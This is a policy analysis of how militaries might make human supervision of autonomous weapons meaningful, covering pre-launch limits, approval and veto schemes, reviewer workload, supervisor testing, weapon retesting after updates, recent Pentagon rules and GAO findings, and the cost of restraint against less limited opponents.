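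On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Unless the court does so, the Pentagon can continue to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

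## What would make supervision more than nominal?

The US directive, the Senate bill and the CCW draft don't specify how many weapons one person may watch or what that person must be able to see. A military that wants real supervision can set these requirements itself. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, a NATO research group lists 17 possible methods, from design guidelines to training and ways of measuring situation awareness, and stresses that there is no universal solution. One reason is that the methods address different failures. A better radio might overcome jamming, for example, but it can't help a supervisor who has stopped looking. The methods also differ in how many missed targets they cause and how much staff and time they require.

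### Limits set before launch

Limits on area, duration, target type and number of attacks don't depend on an alert supervisor, and most don't depend on a radio link. The same is true of a rule against attacking people or striking near civilians. These limits reduce the number of mistakes somebody has to catch.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone searches 40 square kilometres for four hours. In each square kilometre, it encounters two civilian vehicles an hour that resemble its target, for a total of 320. If it mistakes 1% of them for military vehicles, it makes about three wrong attacks, and a supervisor who stops 60% of those still lets more than one through. If the commander limits the search to ten square kilometres and one hour, the drone encounters 20 such vehicles and makes an average of 0.2 wrong attacks, even without a supervisor. But it also searches a sixteenth as much,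 so it will miss most real targets unless the commander already knows roughly where they are.

A limit on the number of attacks protects against errors that a whole fleet shares. If all twenty drones mistake the same type of tractor for a missile launcher, but the fleet must pause after three strikes until a person has checked the results, they would hit at most three tractors before the check. The drones would have to keep count together, so where jamming cuts the links between them, each drone would need its own limit. The pause would also let most of a real enemy column escape.

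Limiting the types of target a weapon may attack works best when few civilian objects look like those targets. Tanks are easier to tell from civilian vehicles than pickup trucks are, though an enemy who learns of the limit may move in pickups. Ruling out attacks on people removes some of the hardest judgements the software would have to make, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. An army facing infantry assaults would find that limit the most damaging to its defence.

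No published experiment measures how well such limits work. The best evidence is that militaries have used autonomous weapons for decades, mostly against objects in places without civilians. Just Security argues that a commander's limits can do more than last-minute interventions.

The limits fail when the scene changes after launch. Suppose there is a 5% chance each hour that something makes them wrong, such as a closed bridge that sends ambulances down the target road. The chance is about 34% over an eight-hour mission. Eight one-hour missions would cover the same period and let the commander account for the closed bridge before the next launch, but only if somebody checks the road again each time.

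### Approval for some attacks, a veto for others

A weapon can wait for approval before attacking uncertain or high-risk targets and attack the rest unless a person vetoes it. Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher of Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, make a similar recommendation in their work on human control. JURIST quotes it as calling for systems that "allow human intervention and require their input in specific steps of the targeting cycle", wording that comes from the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of researchers. Such a system gives the supervisor a veto and also makes the weapon wait for input at certain steps, which designers still have to choose.

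In the earlier example with twenty drones, the reviewer received 120 alerts an hour, six of them wrong, had time to check 80, and caught 80% of the mistakes among those. Suppose the software now sends 60 alerts for approval and lets the other 60 proceed unless the reviewer vetoes them. The reviewer checks all of the first group, then has time for 20 of the second. How many mistakes get through depends on how well the software sorts the wrong alerts into the first group.

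| Wrong alerts that the software sends for approval | Wrong attacks an hour | Correct attacks an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 6 | 1.7 | 114 |
| 3 of 6 | 2.8 | 114 |
| 1 of 6 | 3.9 | 114 |

Sorting alerts at random let 2.8 wrong attacks through, the same number as a veto for everything. Good sorting prevents about one wrong attack an hour without blocking any correct ones. Bad sorting is worse than none, because the reviewer spends most of the hour on the wrong alerts.

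Sorting alerts by the software's confidence is risky because the software can be confident and wrong in unfamiliar conditions. A safer rule would also require approval for some alerts regardless of confidence, for example when there are houses within 500 metres, the vehicle is a model that civilians drive, or the force hasn't used the weapon in that place before.

Approval may take less time than its critics fear. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Paul Scharre's argument that people would only need to authorise targets, since many missiles and torpedoes already guide themselves after launch.

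### Workload caps and minimum review times

A military can cap the number of weapons per supervisor. By the earlier calculation, one reviewer can handle nine drones while staying busy no more than 70% of the time, if each drone sends an alert every ten minutes. But if an enemy convoy appears and each drone starts sending an alert every two minutes, the reviewer gets 270 alerts an hour, which would take more than three hours to review. A cap on the number of alerts in a reviewer's queue would work better. Once the queue is full, drones with new alerts would hold their attacks or send the alerts to another reviewer. The military must then keep spare reviewers for busy periods or accept that targets will escape during them.

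Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defences that must respond without delay would be exempt. The organisation says people can't build even minimal situation awareness in less than about three seconds, and gain little after about seven. It bases these figures partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. Drivers know what a road looks like, so an operator judging an unfamiliar vehicle on a thermal camera may need longer.

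A five-second delay is small for most ground attacks, but the organisation accepts that it guarantees little. The officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target took four times the proposed minimum. The organisation writes that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, whereas the British inquiry gave about a minute. If the British figure is right, a five-second rule would have changed nothing, because the crew lacked evidence more than time. The proposal's main value is that commanders would have to justify removing the human decision.

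### Why the right mix depends on the weapon

The table applies these measures to three of the cases where militaries most want autonomy.

| | Ship under missile attack | Drone hunting vehicles under jamming | Armed uncrewed submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits before use | Fast incoming objects, close to the ship, and automatic fire only when the captain expects an attack | Small area, short mission, vehicles that few civilians drive | Deep water away from shipping, submarines only, weapons that disarm after a set time |
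| Person's role | Veto, mostly by switching the system off | Approval before the drone enters the jammed area | Approval through a relay or at the surface |
| If the link fails | Rarely matters, because the crew is aboard | Finish an attack on an approved target, otherwise return | Hold fire and keep following |
| Main cost | Danger to friendly aircraft | Targets found after the link fails escape | The target escapes, or the submarine reveals itself |

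The columns differ mostly because holding fire has different consequences in each. A ship that holds fire may lose its crew, so that isn't a safe default for ships. A drone that turns back from a truck usually loses one chance to destroy it. An uncrewed submarine has no crew to save, and a mistaken torpedo could start a war, so its designers have the best reason to make it wait.

### Checking the supervisor

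Real mistakes are often too rare to show whether a supervisor is paying attention. If alerts come every ten minutes and one in 200 is wrong, a supervisor sees about five wrong ones in 20 eight-hour shifts. If instructors plant two false targets in every shift, they get 40 results in the same period. Catching 32 of the 40 targets would suggest a true detection rate of 80%, give or take about 12 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish this supervisor from one who catches half, but not from one who catches 75%.

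Planted errors address complacency and fading attention, and two extra reviews a shift take little time. The system must ensure that approving a planted target can never release a real weapon. Instructors can plant only errors they have thought of, so a supervisor may pass every test and still miss one that nobody anticipated. Training also needs varied scenarios, since retrained Patriot crews still made mistakes when events did not follow the script.

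Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's CSET says service members need to recognise when they shouldn't hand a decision to a machine (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, Military Times, 2026). Specialist careers might give them the experience to do so. The team creating the Autonomous Warfare Command had until 4 December 2026 to give the services directions on robotics career fields, Vincent reports. None of the deadlines in her report concerns how many errors a supervisor must be able to catch.

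A trained supervisor still needs evidence that doesn't come from the software under review. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes research in which tape on a stop sign made image-recognition software read it as a speed limit sign. A person would probably recognise the stop sign in the raw picture, but would not know anything was wrong if they saw only the label. A second drone at another angle or a current map of schools can also help. These require bandwidth, equipment and time, and they add little if they share the first sensor's weakness.

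Militaries should record how often supervisors override the machine and how often they are right to. The override rate alone doesn't show how well someone supervises, because two supervisors could each veto 1% of attacks but differ in how often their vetoes are right.

| | Good machine, attentive supervisor | Poor machine, inattentive supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
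| Wrong proposals | 10 | 100 |
| Vetoes | 10 | 10 |
| Vetoes of wrong proposals | 9 | 5 |
| Wrong attacks that go ahead | 1 | 95 |

A commander who saw only the vetoes would think the two teams were equally good. Checking whether each veto was justified helps, but it can still mislead, because a supervisor who stops one obvious mistake and misses 99 others has made only justified vetoes.

People who took no part in the attacks therefore also need to review a random sample of those that went ahead. If they check 50 and find five wrong, roughly one attack in ten is probably wrong, though a sample that small leaves wide uncertainty. The work is slow, and after a strike they may be unable to tell who was in the vehicle, but they can at least check whether the evidence on the screen supported the attack. Commanders also have to avoid rewarding a low override rate, or supervisors will learn not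 to use the veto.

### Testing the weapon, and testing it again

Pentagon policy already calls for demanding tests. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *DoDD 3000.09*, requires weapons to work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026) covers adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail, and runtime assurance, in which separate safeguards monitor the system during operation. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational tests of autonomous systems.

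Showing that errors are rare takes many trials. In the earlier calculation, unreviewed drones needed an error rate below about 0.7% to match the old software with human approval. To be 95% confident of that, testers would need about 430 trials without a mistake. Snow, a new region or a new kind of decoy could each require another series of trials.

Project Maven shows why it matters which region a system's training data comes from. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maven's image recognition was trained mainly on data from Afghanistan. When Americans tried to use it to track refugees in Ukraine, it wasn't useful until the developers added satellite images of the country.

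Just Security says no testing regime can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts. Test results are still useful for setting limits before launch. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants every military AI system to come with a document listing its training data, known failures and unsuitable uses, and wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. That would expose problems while changes are still cheap, but the version troops receive may differ from the one that was certified.

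Software updates create the same difficulty after the drones are fielded. An update that helps drones recognise a new launcher may also make them mistake a fire engine for one, and every drone that installs it will immediately have the same fault. After each update, testers can repeat the old trials, add tests for every past mistake, and install the update on two drones before the other eighteen. Long delays are also risky, because drones without the update keep their old faults and the enemy keeps changing its decoys.

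New Pentagon software rules took effect on 8 September 2026. They treat AI-generated code as unverified and require a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. But code review alone can't catch every problem in a targeting system, because engineers can change what the weapon attacks by retraining a neural network on new images, without changing the surrounding code.

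The Defense Science Board (2024) wants testing to continue into training and operations. Incident reports would make that possible, especially reports of near misses, which the Senate bill's register would collect. Reports help only if units share them quickly and crews can report their own mistakes without expecting punishment.

### Testing under pressure to field weapons faster

Senator Gallego's warning about rushed testing concerns a policy whose main review already had little public record. In 2019, a spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed that review, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Either no weapon had met the criteria or officials had granted waivers.

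A counter-drone memo that Defense Secretary Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 shows how the Pentagon speeds up approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and that officials may give interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The official announcement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, doesn't define a material change. If officials don't count retraining a targeting model as a material change, a weapon could behave differently without a new review.

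These rules are easier to defend for counter-drone systems than they would be for drones that hunt trucks, because a base without defences may suffer an attack while officials wait for more tests. The memo also leaves the rules for operating the systems unchanged.

The GAO, Congress's audit agency, has found weaknesses in the Pentagon's wider oversight of AI. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, counts 378 reported uses of AI across the department. The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of 64 planned efforts were still incomplete in April, according to Military Times.

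The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including target recognition and surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after fielding. Six had identified operational risks, perhaps only because their teams had looked for them. Ten projects can't represent 378, and some were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors a system, it can't produce the override and incident records that would show its supervision is only nominal.

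### Would a less restrained opponent win?

Every limit sacrifices some military effectiveness. In the example with twenty drones, requiring human approval blocked 38 correct attacks an hour, and an enemy that didn't require it would lose none. Over months, that difference could decide a campaign. This objection to limits is strongest when jamming is heavy or missiles are arriving, so a sensible scheme loosens the human role in missile defence and lets a jammed drone finish an approved attack.

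Unreliable weapons also endanger the side that uses them. After Patriot's errors killed three coalition airmen in 2003, its crews lost the authority to fire without permission, which took away much of the system's speed. Gallego warned that an enemy might deliberately provoke such accidents. Soldiers who don't trust a weapon may also leave it unused. The GAO report likewise says the Pentagon must develop AI responsibly for troops to adopt it quickly and confidently.

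This reply supports some measures much better than others. A military has selfish reasons to test its weapons against deception, retest them after updates and keep a way to stop the whole fleet. Those reasons are weaker for a drone that reliably spares friendly troops but sometimes hits farmers behind enemy lines. The case for not using autonomous weapons near civilians or against people therefore has to rest mainly on the law and the value of the lives at risk, even when the limit means giving up a military advantage.
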